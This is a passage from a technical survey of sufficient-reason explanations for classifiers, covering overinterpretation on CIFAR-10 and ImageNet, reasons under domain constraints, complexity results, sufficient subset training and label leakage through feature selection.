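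This can hide a serious fault. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, mention a skin cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers that dermatologists had placed in photographs when they already suspected cancer. Let x1 mean that a mole looks malignant and x2 that a ruler is present. If the two always occur together in the clinic's photographs, a model that uses only the ruler is perfectly accurate there. But if a patient photographs a malignant mole at home without a ruler, the input is (1, 0) and the model misses the cancer. The reason {x2} would have revealed this fault, although it depends on an input absent from the data.

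Whether an unrealistic test is useful thus depends on whether the model might receive similar inputs. A photograph of a malignant mole without a ruler is ordinary outside the clinic. No camera produces a photograph in which 95% of the pixels have been replaced by the average colour, so the model's behaviour on such an image matters only if it reveals something about its behaviour on whole images. Carter and colleagues tried to show that it does.

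### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

SIS, which masks one pixel at a time, found subsets of pixels that kept the model's confidence at 99% or more in three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The subsets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels, and looked meaningless to people.

To test whether such subsets contain real patterns, Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels that SIS masked last in each training and test image, then trained new networks on these pixels. For comparison, they did the same with a random 5%. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

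| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full images | Chosen 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Chosen 5% | Chosen 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Four people classified 100 of the chosen subsets with an average accuracy of 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy was 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. Comparing them with the new networks is a little unfair, because those networks had trained on tens of thousands of sparse images and the participants had no practice. But the original networks had not trained on sparse images either, and they were slightly more confident on the chosen 5% of pixels than on the full images. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018)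 similarly found that text models kept their predictions after unimportant words were removed, even when people could no longer classify the remaining text well.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model classifies an image confidently from parts that mean nothing to people. They argue that the chosen pixels reflect real statistical patterns in the benchmark, since networks trained only on those pixels do well on new images. If they are right, unfamiliar inputs don't fully explain the odd subsets.

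### Do the pixels contain the answer, or does the choice of pixels?

The retraining experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the choice of pixels can reveal the class. SIS chose the pixels in each test image to support the class the original network predicted from the full image. A new network could learn which patterns of chosen pixels go with which class, and so recover the original network's prediction.

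*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector that sees the whole input can pass on the class by selecting a single feature, provided there are at least as many features as classes. For example, it might keep the first pixel for every aeroplane and the second for every car, and another model could then classify the images perfectly from the pixel's position, ignoring its colour. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this label leakage, and defines feature leakage as the selection revealing the values of features that were left out. Both papers mainly concern selectors that learn to choose features. SIS is not trained or rewarded for encoding the class, but it may still favour different pixels for different classes. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that tests based on retraining can reward a method for encoding the label in the locations of the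 removed features.

The supplementary results of Carter and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. A ResNet20 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy, above the 92.5% that a ResNet20 reaches on full images. VGG16 also reached 94.9% on these pixels. On pixels chosen by a ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16 reached only about 92.5%. Accuracy follows the network that chose the pixels, even when a stronger network classifies them. A twentieth of an image probably could not help a weaker network beat its own result on the whole image unless the choice of pixels carried information about the stronger network's prediction. Carter and colleagues instead interpret these results as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals for any architecture. Training a classifier on the locations alone, with every chosen pixel painted white, would show how much information the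 locations carry.

Random pixels avoid this problem, since their locations can't depend on the class. Networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels got about half of the images right, so even a few scattered pixels contain real information. The effect is stronger on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The Inception v3 network reached 64.5% accuracy there when trained on a random 10% of the pixels, not far below the 71.4% it reached with a chosen 10%.

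But a version of Inception v3 trained on full images got only 0.75% right with a random 10% of the pixels. Both versions received the same fraction of each image, so nearly all of the difference comes from whether the network was trained on such images. A sufficiency test on the ordinary network would reject most of these random subsets, although they often contain enough information to identify the class. The experiment therefore supports the claims that benchmarks contain patterns people can't see and that masked inputs are a poor way to find out which patterns an ordinary model uses.

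The chosen subsets also depend heavily on the particular network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many patterns and that each network learns to rely on different ones. The result fits Hase and colleagues' argument just as well, because the random start is one of the influences that people don't expect to find in an explanation. In both accounts the subset describes only one network, so it is a mistake to read it as a general explanation of how photographs of dogs are recognised.

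Even the positions of the pixels don't reliably show what a network uses. On ImageNet, subsets that kept 90% confidence covered 9% of the image on average and were concentrated along the borders. They showed the plate and the table for a pizza, and the sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues found these subsets with a faster version of SIS that masks 100 pixels at a time, in an order based on gradients. When they ran a gradient version on CIFAR-10, the subsets were also concentrated at the edges, although those from the original SIS mostly were not. One network's subsets did gather at the bottom edge under the original SIS, but moved towards the centre when ties between pixels were broken at random. All of these subsets pass the test, so the border pixels are sufficient for the prediction, but this doesn't show that the network relies on them more than on the pizza.

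### Evidence from newer models

Newer vision models still give the right class for images that are almost entirely blank. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The method ranks pixels by how much they seem to contribute to the class, then adds them to a blank image in that order until the model gives the original class again. On average, the added pixels covered 5.4% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion parameters, and about 25% for an older Inception model. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that virtually every test image was out-of-distribution.

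They offer two explanations for the small subsets. A model that recognises a peacock from a twentieth of the picture may work well on unfamiliar inputs, or it may be overfitted and classify images on too little evidence. Subset size alone can't show which is true, and studies disagree on how it relates to errors. Kelly and colleagues found that subsets for misclassified images were larger, by about 2.6% of the image, while Carter and colleagues had found them smaller on CIFAR-10. This may be because Carter and colleagues required high confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only the same top class. The two studies used similar fillers, but their models, images and search methods also differed.

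Different models still depend on different pixels. Kelly and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of the five architectures, on a scale where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical subsets. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, also found that different architectures often rely on different regions. They filled the left-out area with a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the same image, so the differences aren't limited to blank fillers, though such mixtures are hardly realistic either.

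It is less clear how deep the fault lies. Sridhar and colleagues measured the skew in a model's predictions by comparing how often it predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. They found a skew in a vision transformer on medical images, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and in boosted trees on patient records. A simple linear adjustment of the models' output scores removed much of it without changing the models' internals, so they conclude that the skew is often superficial. This makes the "healthy" prediction on the masked brain scan look more like a bad default than a failure to detect the tumour. But anyone who wants an explanation to be faithful to the model in use can object that the adjusted model is a different one.

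Minimal subsets of language-model prompts can be quite intelligible. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a prompt containing a worked example of turning programming requests into logical formulas. They deleted pieces of the example as long as the model still produced the same formulas for two test cases, and repeated each successful test to rule out luck. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they removed 65.3% of the characters on average, and 87.3% in the most extreme run. The deletions removed the ordinary prose and left mostly labels, conditions and formulas. Some models' shortened prompts also worked on other models, unlike the CIFAR-10 subsets, which failed even on a second copy of the same network.

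One explanation is that language models are trained on text that includes lists, fragments and notes, so a prompt with the prose deleted is closer to their training data than a nearly blank photograph is to an image classifier's. The task may also have helped, because the surviving text has the same format as the required answer. The study covered only one task and two test cases, so it can't show whether minimal prompts would make as much sense for a question about history or a request for advice.

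## Can sufficiency be tested on realistic inputs only?

Sufficiency can be tested on realistic inputs alone, provided there is a way to separate them from unrealistic ones. The method may be a list of logical constraints, such as "no man is pregnant", a second model that detects unfamiliar inputs, or a generative model that fills in the left-out features with plausible values. Excluding unrealistic inputs never makes the smallest reason larger and often makes it much smaller. However, the reason may then consist of features that the model never uses, and it can be harder to find.

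### Why reasons shrink

Let C be the set of realistic inputs, which must include x. S is a constrained sufficient reason if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z such that (x_S; z) is in C.

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. If sufficiency is tested on all inputs, a reason might be "the patient got drug A and did not get drug B". If it is tested only on realistic inputs, "the patient got drug A" is enough. A constraint can shorten a reason much more than this. If a model returns 1 exactly when all n features are 1, and every realistic input with x1 = 1 has the other features equal to 1 too, the reason shrinks from n features to {x1}.

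A subset that passes the test over all inputs also passes the constrained test, because the constrained test only drops some of the mixed inputs. Some of the subset's features may now be unnecessary, and deleting them one at a time, until no more can be removed, leaves a subset-minimal constrained reason. Every ordinary reason therefore contains such a reason, and the smallest constrained reason has at most as many features as the smallest ordinary one.

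A reason that is sufficient on realistic inputs may not be sufficient on all inputs. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that returns the majority of three binary features, which we can picture as the votes of three reviewers. Reviewers a and b vote to accept a paper and c votes to reject it, so the model accepts, and the only subset-minimal reason is {a, b}. Now suppose that whenever c votes to reject, a and b both vote to accept. Then {c} is a constrained reason, because c's vote to reject guarantees acceptance on every input the constraint allows. It is logically correct to explain that the model accepted the paper because c voted to reject it, even though c's vote counted against acceptance.

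The definition ignores unrealistic inputs. Gorji and Rubin also consider counting them as inputs that change the prediction. This makes reasons longer, because they must also guarantee that the input is realistic.

### Measured changes in size

Some constraints follow from how the data are coded. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict recovery from head injuries. Seven yes-or-no features recorded the patient's age band, so exactly one of them had to be "yes". When this constraint was ignored, the reason for one patient's prediction had four conditions: not in age band 6, not in age band 7, and two clinical findings. With the constraint, "in age band 1" could replace the first two. The shorter reason applies to fewer patients, so Gorji and Rubin report both. Among the 5,440 possible inputs with no reason shorter than three conditions, the share that needed five conditions fell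 from 44% to 7%, but these 5,440 were only 5% of all possible inputs.

Yu and colleagues instead extracted constraints from data. Their program looks for if-then rules that have no exceptions in the dataset, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". It found about 2,000 rules per dataset on average, usually within 30 seconds. The table shows the average number of features in the smallest reason, without and with these rules, for boosted trees, binarized networks and decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules.

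| Data | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| Lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| Recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

Across a wider set of datasets, reasons shrank from 17 features to two in the most extreme cases. Contrastive reasons grew because the rules forbid some changes that would otherwise flip the prediction.

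The same extracted rules help show how many of the exceptions that solvers find to Anchors' explanations could occur in reality. With no inputs excluded, only 7% to 24% of the anchors held for every input, depending on the kind of model. When Yu and colleagues excluded inputs that broke an extracted rule, 70% to 74% held. Most of the exceptions therefore seem to depend on unrealistic inputs, but more than a quarter of the anchors still failed.

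### Detectors and generators

Nobody can write down rules for what a photograph looks like, so Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study a detector, a second classifier π that returns 1 for familiar inputs and 0 for others. C is the set of inputs that π accepts. In their example, a decision tree distinguishes small images of the digits 0 and 1. A set of pixels from a 0 might fail the ordinary sufficiency test only because the remaining pixels could be filled in to show part of a cat. A detector that accepts only images of the two digits would exclude such images from the test.

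A detector can be used with a solver, which can search for an input that the detector accepts and that changes the prediction. The detector works badly with random sampling. If it accepted only one in a million random fillings, a single usable test would take about a million draws.

A generative model avoids this waste by sampling plausible values directly, conditional on x_S. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) defines sufficiency through this kind of sampling, and the probabilistic circuit of Wang and colleagues is one such model. The guarantee is weaker than with constraints or a detector, because a probabilistic reason may still have realistic exceptions.

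### Reasons made of features the model ignores

In the earlier example, two features are always equal in the data, and three models return x1, x2 and "x1 AND x2". With C = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}, all three models have the same two subset-minimal reasons at (1, 1), namely {x1} and {x2}. Gorji and Rubin require any good definition to give the same reasons for models that agree on all realistic inputs. The explanation then doesn't depend on the random start of training, and nobody can manipulate it by changing the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs. However, {x2} also becomes a sufficient reason for the model that uses only x1.

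Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous. One of their examples applies to a model that approves a drug for everyone who isn't pregnant. For a man, {man} is a constrained reason because men can't be pregnant, although the model doesn't use the patient's sex. There can also be very many of these reasons. Suppose a model uses only the last of 11 features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are. If all 11 are 1, any five of the other ten form a subset-minimal reason, so there are 252 reasons that leave out the only feature the model uses.

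Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping only the reasons that apply to the most realistic inputs. "Not pregnant" applies to all men and most women, and "man" applies only to men, so their rule keeps "not pregnant". The rule doesn't help when two features x1 and x2 are always equal, because {x1} and {x2} apply to the same inputs. Their method then keeps one of the two, and the definition allows this to be the one the model ignores.

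Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A man who wants to know whether the model could refuse him the drug can rely on {man}, because the reason holds for every possible patient. But the same reason would mislead an auditor into thinking that the model treats men and women differently. Such a reason can also hide a feature that the model does use. If a model uses only an applicant's hometown, and everyone from the rich towns went to the same few schools, the reason may name the school instead of the hometown. These reasons shouldn't be used as advice either, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect on the prediction.

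A constrained reason also fails if its constraint stops holding. In the skin cancer example, a model that uses only the ruler has {the mole looks malignant} as a constrained reason as long as every such mole is photographed beside a ruler. A doctor who trusts that reason will wrongly expect the model to predict cancer when such a mole is photographed at home without a ruler. Constraints that are true by definition, such as belonging to exactly one age band, are safer to rely on than regularities in one clinic's records.

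The proof that reasons shrink suggests a way to exclude features that the model ignores. The method first finds a subset-minimal reason over all inputs, then deletes further features while checking sufficiency only on inputs that satisfy the constraints. Each feature in the first reason can change the model's output on some input, so the final reason contains no ignored features. For the drug model this gives {not pregnant}, and for the three reviewers it gives {a} or {b} instead of {c}. The drawbacks are that the method needs an ordinary search first and may return a larger reason than the smallest constrained one.

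### How much harder does the search become?

Restricting the test to realistic inputs doesn't change the complexity class for a model that can express logical formulas. Gorji and Rubin show that the constrained reasons for a positive prediction are exactly the ordinary reasons for the formula "if the input is realistic, the model returns 1". A ReLU network can compute this formula if it can compute both the realism condition and the original model, so existing algorithms apply to the combined network.

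For simpler models, a detector can make the problem much harder. Amir and colleagues prove that explaining a model with a detector is, under mild conditions, at least as hard as explaining the detector itself. If the detector is a neural network, the question of whether there is a reason with at most k features has the following complexity:

| Model | All inputs | Inputs a network detector accepts |
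|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A slightly adapted version of their argument shows why. Given any network g and input x, we can build a classifier f that returns 1 for x and 0 for everything else, which even a small tree can do. We can then build a detector that accepts x and every input that g classifies differently from x. A subset S passes the constrained test for f only if x is the only accepted input that matches x on S. This happens exactly when g gives the same class to every input that matches x on S, so explaining the trivial model f is as hard as explaining g.

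Checking sufficiency can become hard even with a simple detector. Suppose the classifier and detector are the two linear models from the earlier ensemble, so the classifier tests whether a weighted sum is at least 10 and the detector tests whether the same sum is at most 10. An input the detector accepts then gets a different prediction from the input of all 0s only if its sum is exactly 10. Checking whether even the empty set is sufficient for the all-0s input is therefore the subset sum problem again. Amir and colleagues use a similar pair of bounds to prove that finding the smallest change that flips the prediction becomes NP-complete.

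Two decision trees are easier to combine. Attaching a copy of the detector to every leaf of the classifier gives a single tree, which returns the class predicted for the original input wherever the detector rejects an input. If both trees have 100 leaves, the combined tree has at most 10,000, and the usual methods for trees work on it.

With logical constraints, the difficulty for trees depends on the form of the constraints. To check a subset S, one must determine for each leaf of another class whether some realistic input matches x on S and reaches that leaf. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) proves that finding even a subset-minimal reason is NP-hard for arbitrary constraints. It still takes polynomial time if each constraint links only two conditions. For example, a tree that tests whether an income is at least $30,000 and whether it is at least $40,000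 needs the constraint that the second condition implies the first. Finding the smallest reason is hard in either case, as it is without constraints.

These results concern the worst case, and in practice the extracted rules add little computing time. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the average time per reason with the rules fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for binarized networks and rose from 80 to 82 milliseconds for boosted trees.

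Cooper and Amgoud prefer reasons that apply to many inputs, which makes the problem even harder. Checking that no other reason applies to more inputs is complete for Π₂ᵖ, which is Σ₂ᵖ with "yes" and "no" swapped. They therefore also consider testing sufficiency only on the rows of a dataset. With m rows and n features, finding a subset-minimal reason then takes on the order of mn² steps for any model. But the reasons for different predictions can now contradict each other. If the dataset contains no platypus, "it feeds its young milk" may be sufficient for "mammal" and "it lays eggs" for "not a mammal", although a platypus does both.

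### Errors in the constraints, detector or generator

Constraints can come from how the data is coded, from an expert or from a search like that of Yu and colleagues. A missing constraint leaves some unrealistic inputs in the test, so the reason may be too large, but it still holds for every realistic input. A false constraint is worse, because it removes realistic inputs that might have changed the prediction.

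Rules extracted from data are likely to include false ones. Yu and colleagues found that the average rule held for about 99% of unseen records. With 2,000 such rules, an unseen record would break about 20 on average, though a few unusual records may account for most of the violations. Breaking one rule is enough to exclude a record from the test, so the shorter reasons in the table and the higher scores for Anchors may come partly from excluding real cases.

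The record being explained, x, may break a rule too. Fixing the features in that rule then excludes every mixed input, so the subset passes whatever the model predicts. The theorem of Yu and colleagues avoids this by assuming that x obeys the rules, so a program should check that first. Their software can also report which rules a reason depends on. It removes the rules one at a time and restores any whose removal makes the subset fail. A user who doubts one of the remaining rules can then reject the reason.

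A detector's errors have the same two effects. Accepting an unrealistic input can make the reason too large, and rejecting a realistic one can make the guarantee false. Exact methods are especially sensitive to wrong acceptances, because the solver searches all mixed inputs for one that the detector accepts and the model classifies differently. A single such input disqualifies the subset, even if it is unrealistic. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard in theory and practice, and treat the detector as an approximation.

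A generator can fail by producing too little variety. If it always places dogs on grass, the test can't determine whether the same pixels would be enough for a dog on a beach. A generator can also add misleading evidence, as a language model may when it replaces missing words in a review. Even a perfect generator can make features that the classifier ignores appear sufficient. Given only a dog's ears, it will usually draw the rest of the dog, so the ears pass the test even if the classifier uses only the nose.

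## Can a model be trained to give its own sufficient reasons?

A network can learn to output a subset of its input features along with each prediction, which makes a separate search unnecessary. The subsets often pass tests of sufficiency and take a fraction of a second to produce. But they aren't proven sufficient, they may be larger than necessary, and they explain the newly trained network, not one already in use.

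### Training on randomly masked inputs

Sufficiency tests run a model on inputs with parts missing, so one remedy is to train it on such inputs too. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of each text to every training batch. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the original. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but BERT became much more accurate on texts with missing tokens, and how those tokens were replaced hardly mattered anymore. With 80% of the tokens removed, accuracy was only 2.2 points lower when zeros replaced them than when the model skipped them. However, Hase and colleagues can't guarantee that explanations of such a model no longer depend on its random initialization.

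Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, independently used the same remedy for models that predict the next word of a text. They look for the smallest set of earlier words from which the model still makes the same top prediction. In a sentence about the death penalty, the words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" were enough for GPT-2, an early language model, to predict "constitutionality". But without extra training, GPT-2 handles missing words badly. Given only the word "the", anywhere but at the start of a text, its top prediction is another "the". Further training on texts with randomly dropped words fixed this.

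An artificial task shows what a model should learn from such training. Each string has 17 random bits, an equals sign and the majority bit. A model that sees only three bits, all 1s, should give a final 1 a probability of about 0.79, because the other 14 bits could still change the majority. Vafa and colleagues trained one model on full strings and another with some symbols dropped. Both did equally well on full strings, but only the second was suitably uncertain when bits were missing.

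In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues object that random masking doesn't settle which features to hide or how many. The choice of features matters because if a training copy of the review "not good" loses the word "not", the model learns to treat "good" as negative. The number matters because random masking usually leaves mid-sized subsets, while a search for the smallest reason will test small ones. If each of 20 words has an even chance of staying, four or fewer remain less than 1% of the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore vary the number of words they keep. Masking according to real explanations would be better targeted, but Hase and colleagues rejected it because it required too much computation, since one explanation can take thousands of runs of the model.

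### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues avoid this expense by having the network choose the subset itself. In their method, sufficient subset training (SST), each training example x with correct class t goes through four steps:

1. The network produces two outputs from the same hidden layers. One, h1(x), gives a probability for each class. The other, h2(x), gives each feature a value between 0 and 1.
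2. The features with a value of at least τ form the subset S. In the main experiments, τ is 0.5.
3. The network runs a second time, on the mixed input (x_S; z).
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss with three parts:

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

- L_pred = CE(h1(x), t)
- L_faith = CE(h1(x_S; z), the class predicted for x)
- L_card = the sum of the values in h2(x)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the stated class. L_pred rewards correct predictions, L_faith rewards sufficient subsets and L_card rewards small ones. L_faith uses the network's own prediction as its target, so the subset explains wrong predictions too.

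Suppose h2 gives three features the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. S then contains features 1 and 3, and L_card is 1.7. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.6 on the mixed input, L_faith is 0.51. Lowering the value of feature 3 to 0.4 removes it from S and reduces L_card to 1.5. But if the probability on the mixed input then falls to 0.3, L_faith rises to 1.20. The coefficients λ and ξ determine which subset has the lower total loss. Bassan and colleagues fix λ at 1 and choose ξ by trial.

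The choice of replacement values z depends on the kind of sufficiency wanted. Baseline masking uses one fixed filler, and probabilistic masking draws random values. Robust masking uses an adversarial attack, which starts at a random point within ε of x and repeatedly nudges the features outside S in the direction that increases the loss. The features in S stay fixed throughout. After training, the network produces a prediction and its subset in a single run.

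### Results on images

Bassan and colleagues compared SST with three other methods. Anchors adds conditions to a rule, SIS masks one feature at a time, and a gradient search adjusts all the pixels together. SST used robust masking with ε set to 0.12. The table gives the average share of pixels in the subset and, in brackets, the robust faithfulness, which here is the share of subsets that kept the prediction under attack.

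| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% (97.51%) | 20.88% (86.47%) | 20.29% (88.94%) | 119 seconds |
| SIS | 2.35% (98.08%) | 0.87% (84.64%) | 0.15% (77.32%) | 262 seconds |
| Gradient search | 40.36% (97.56%) | 60.7% (92.41%) | 78.97% (90.92%) | 267 seconds |
| SST | 1.42% (99.28%) | 12.99% (90.43%) | 0.46% (80.88%) | about 0.0001 seconds |

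On MNIST, SST produced the smallest and most faithful subsets, with about 11 pixels each. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SIS produced smaller subsets than SST, and gradient search produced more faithful ones. Compared with ordinary training, SST raised accuracy by 0.15% on MNIST but lowered it by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet.

The high scores on MNIST depend on the kind of test. The next table shows how often the same subsets passed three tests. The robust and probabilistic tests change each left-out pixel by at most ε, while the baseline test turns it black.

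| Source of the subsets | Size | Robust | Probabilistic | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |
| SST, robust masking | 1.42% | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| SST, probabilistic masking | 0.65% | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| SST, baseline masking | 23.69% | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

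An ε of 0.12 is about an eighth of the range from black to white, so the whole digit stays visible in the robust and probabilistic tests. The 11 pixels therefore determine the prediction only when the rest of the digit is still there and only slightly altered. When all the other pixels are set to black, the network returns the original class 11.82% of the time, about what we would expect if it gave every nearly black image the same class. For subsets that preserve the prediction on a black background, SST needed 24% of the pixels, or about 186, and accuracy fell by 1.26%.

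The same doubt applies to ImageNet. With random changes of up to 0.12, SST kept 0.07% of the pixels, or about 35 in a 224 by 224 image, and 80.05% of these subsets passed. Those 35 pixels probably don't determine the class by themselves, since changes this small leave the rest of the photograph visible.

On CIFAR-10, SST did little better than chance when the left-out pixels took random values. Its subsets contained 50.75% of the pixels, but only 15.95% of the subsets passed, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The subsets' size may also owe little to training. When Bassan and colleagues made the size penalty negligible in an MNIST experiment, the subsets settled at 50% of the pixels. They suggest that h2 had barely moved from its random starting values, about half of which lie above the threshold of 0.5.

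### Results on text

For text, Bassan and colleagues trained BERT to classify IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. One version of sufficient subset training (SST) replaced the tokens outside the chosen subset with MASK, and another replaced them with random tokens.

| Method | IMDB: size | MASK test | Random test | SNLI: size | MASK test | Random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 10% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
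| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| SST, MASK | 29.0% | 98.1% | 75.7% | 39% | 95.9% | 44.8% |
| SST, random tokens | 49.7% | 77.7% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 93.1% | 95.4% |

On text, SST's explanations are larger than those of post-hoc methods, although Bassan and colleagues describe them as significantly smaller in a slide summary. The text explanations are also more faithful under the test they were trained for, but on IMDB they beat SIS by only 0.2 points in the MASK test. The gain is clearest on SNLI, where most of the subsets from the other methods failed both tests. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in every case.

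For one negative review, the MASK version kept single words such as "don't" and "off", while the random-token version kept longer phrases such as "wandering off the tv". Random tokens may contain praise, so the subset needs more negative evidence to outweigh it. Still, half of a long review is a poor summary of why the model classified it as negative.

Both tasks assign one label to a whole text. A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every word, and each prediction needs its own subset. Vafa and colleagues explain that training a selector for this is impractical because these models share their internal representation of each word across predictions, so words left out of one subset can still influence the prediction through another. Computing separate representations for each prediction would take on the order of T³ operations for a text of T words.

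### Different networks and unproven subsets

In the comparisons, Anchors, SIS and gradient search explained ordinary networks, while SST explained the ones it had trained. The results therefore don't show that SST finds better reasons for the same network. Robust masking is also similar to adversarial training, which by itself made reasons smaller in the MNIST experiment of Wu and colleagues. Running Anchors and SIS on the SST networks as well would show how much of the improvement comes from the network and how much from the choice of subset.

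The robust scores also depend on the strength of the attack. An input that changes the prediction may exist even if the attack doesn't find one, and only a verifier can rule it out. The MNIST network has 192 hidden units, so verification should be feasible with a system like FaVeX. Present verifiers are far from able to handle ResNet50, the network used for ImageNet.

Almost one in five of SST's ImageNet subsets failed even against the attack, and the network's output doesn't show which ones. Users can partly protect themselves by testing each subset before relying on it.

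The training also doesn't guarantee small subsets. L_card adds up the values in h2 without counting the features above the threshold. Ten features with values of 0.5 add up to 5, while six with values of 0.99 add up to 5.94, so the larger subset has the smaller penalty. The sizes also vary erratically with the settings. On CIFAR-10, the average subset had 0.91% of the pixels with ε at 0.05 but 10.2% with ε at 0.01. A subset that holds over a wide range also holds over a narrower one, so for a single network the smallest reason can't grow as ε falls. These networks were trained separately, but a tenfold increase suggests that many of the subsets are far from minimal. Changing only the attack's step size moved the average between 7.2% and 19.7%, while the faithfulness stayed close to 90%.

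SST can't explain a model that is already deployed. A bank that retrains its loan model this way gets reasons for the new model's decisions, which may differ from the decisions applicants have already received. SST also takes longer than ordinary training, at about 80 hours on ImageNet compared with 21. SIS could explain about 800 images in the extra time, so SST saves time only for a model that has to explain many predictions.

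### Can the choice of subset give away the answer?

A network that learns to select features can encode the class in its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* demonstrates this with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. One selects a fixed number of features, and the other classifies the input with all other features set to zero. With only one pixel selected per MNIST image, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy. A pixel's brightness can't identify a digit that well, so the first network must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position.

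A separate classifier, EVAL-X, got only 11.4% right from the same pixels. It had learned from randomly masked digits and so could not know the code. (About half the pixels were visible in its training, so single pixels were unfamiliar to it as well, and the figure is only a rough measure of what one pixel reveals.)

The same paper's remedy, REAL-X, trains the predicting network only on random masks, so it can't adapt to the selector. On MNIST, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% by its own measure and 86.7% when EVAL-X evaluated its subsets. A control version that trained both networks together reached 92.8% by its own measure but only 56.9% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected inputs contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

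Signalling can also hide an important feature. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die, and a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can read the blood test and then select only the scan or only the X-ray. The predicting network can infer the blood result from that choice, so the blood test never appears in the explanation. On simulated data with a feature of this kind, L2X and two other jointly trained methods selected the feature in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X selected it in every case.

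Signalling is possible in SST because one network learns both to choose the subset and to classify the mixed input. A black background or a row of MASK tokens makes the pattern of kept features easy to recognise. Training the network to classify whole inputs correctly as well doesn't prevent a code, because masked inputs look so different from whole ones. One or two white pixels could signal ten classes, but SST kept 24% of the pixels on a black background, which is some evidence against an efficient code. Giving SST's subsets to a classifier like EVAL-X would test for signalling more directly.

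A subset that acts as a code for the class can still be sufficient under baseline masking, because the network uses the code to make its prediction. It misleads people who take the kept pixels as evidence for the class. Requiring the prediction to hold for all values of the other pixels would exclude such codes. If one white pixel fixed the class "3" whatever the other pixels were, the network would also classify every real 7 with that pixel white as a 3, which would lower its accuracy.

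### Making signals harder to use

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, discourage signalling by adding an opponent. A selector called Merlin shows part of an image to a classifier called Arthur to help it find the right class. A second selector, Morgana, shows Arthur a part chosen to lead it to a wrong class. Arthur's input doesn't identify which selector chose the part, and Arthur can answer "Don't know!".

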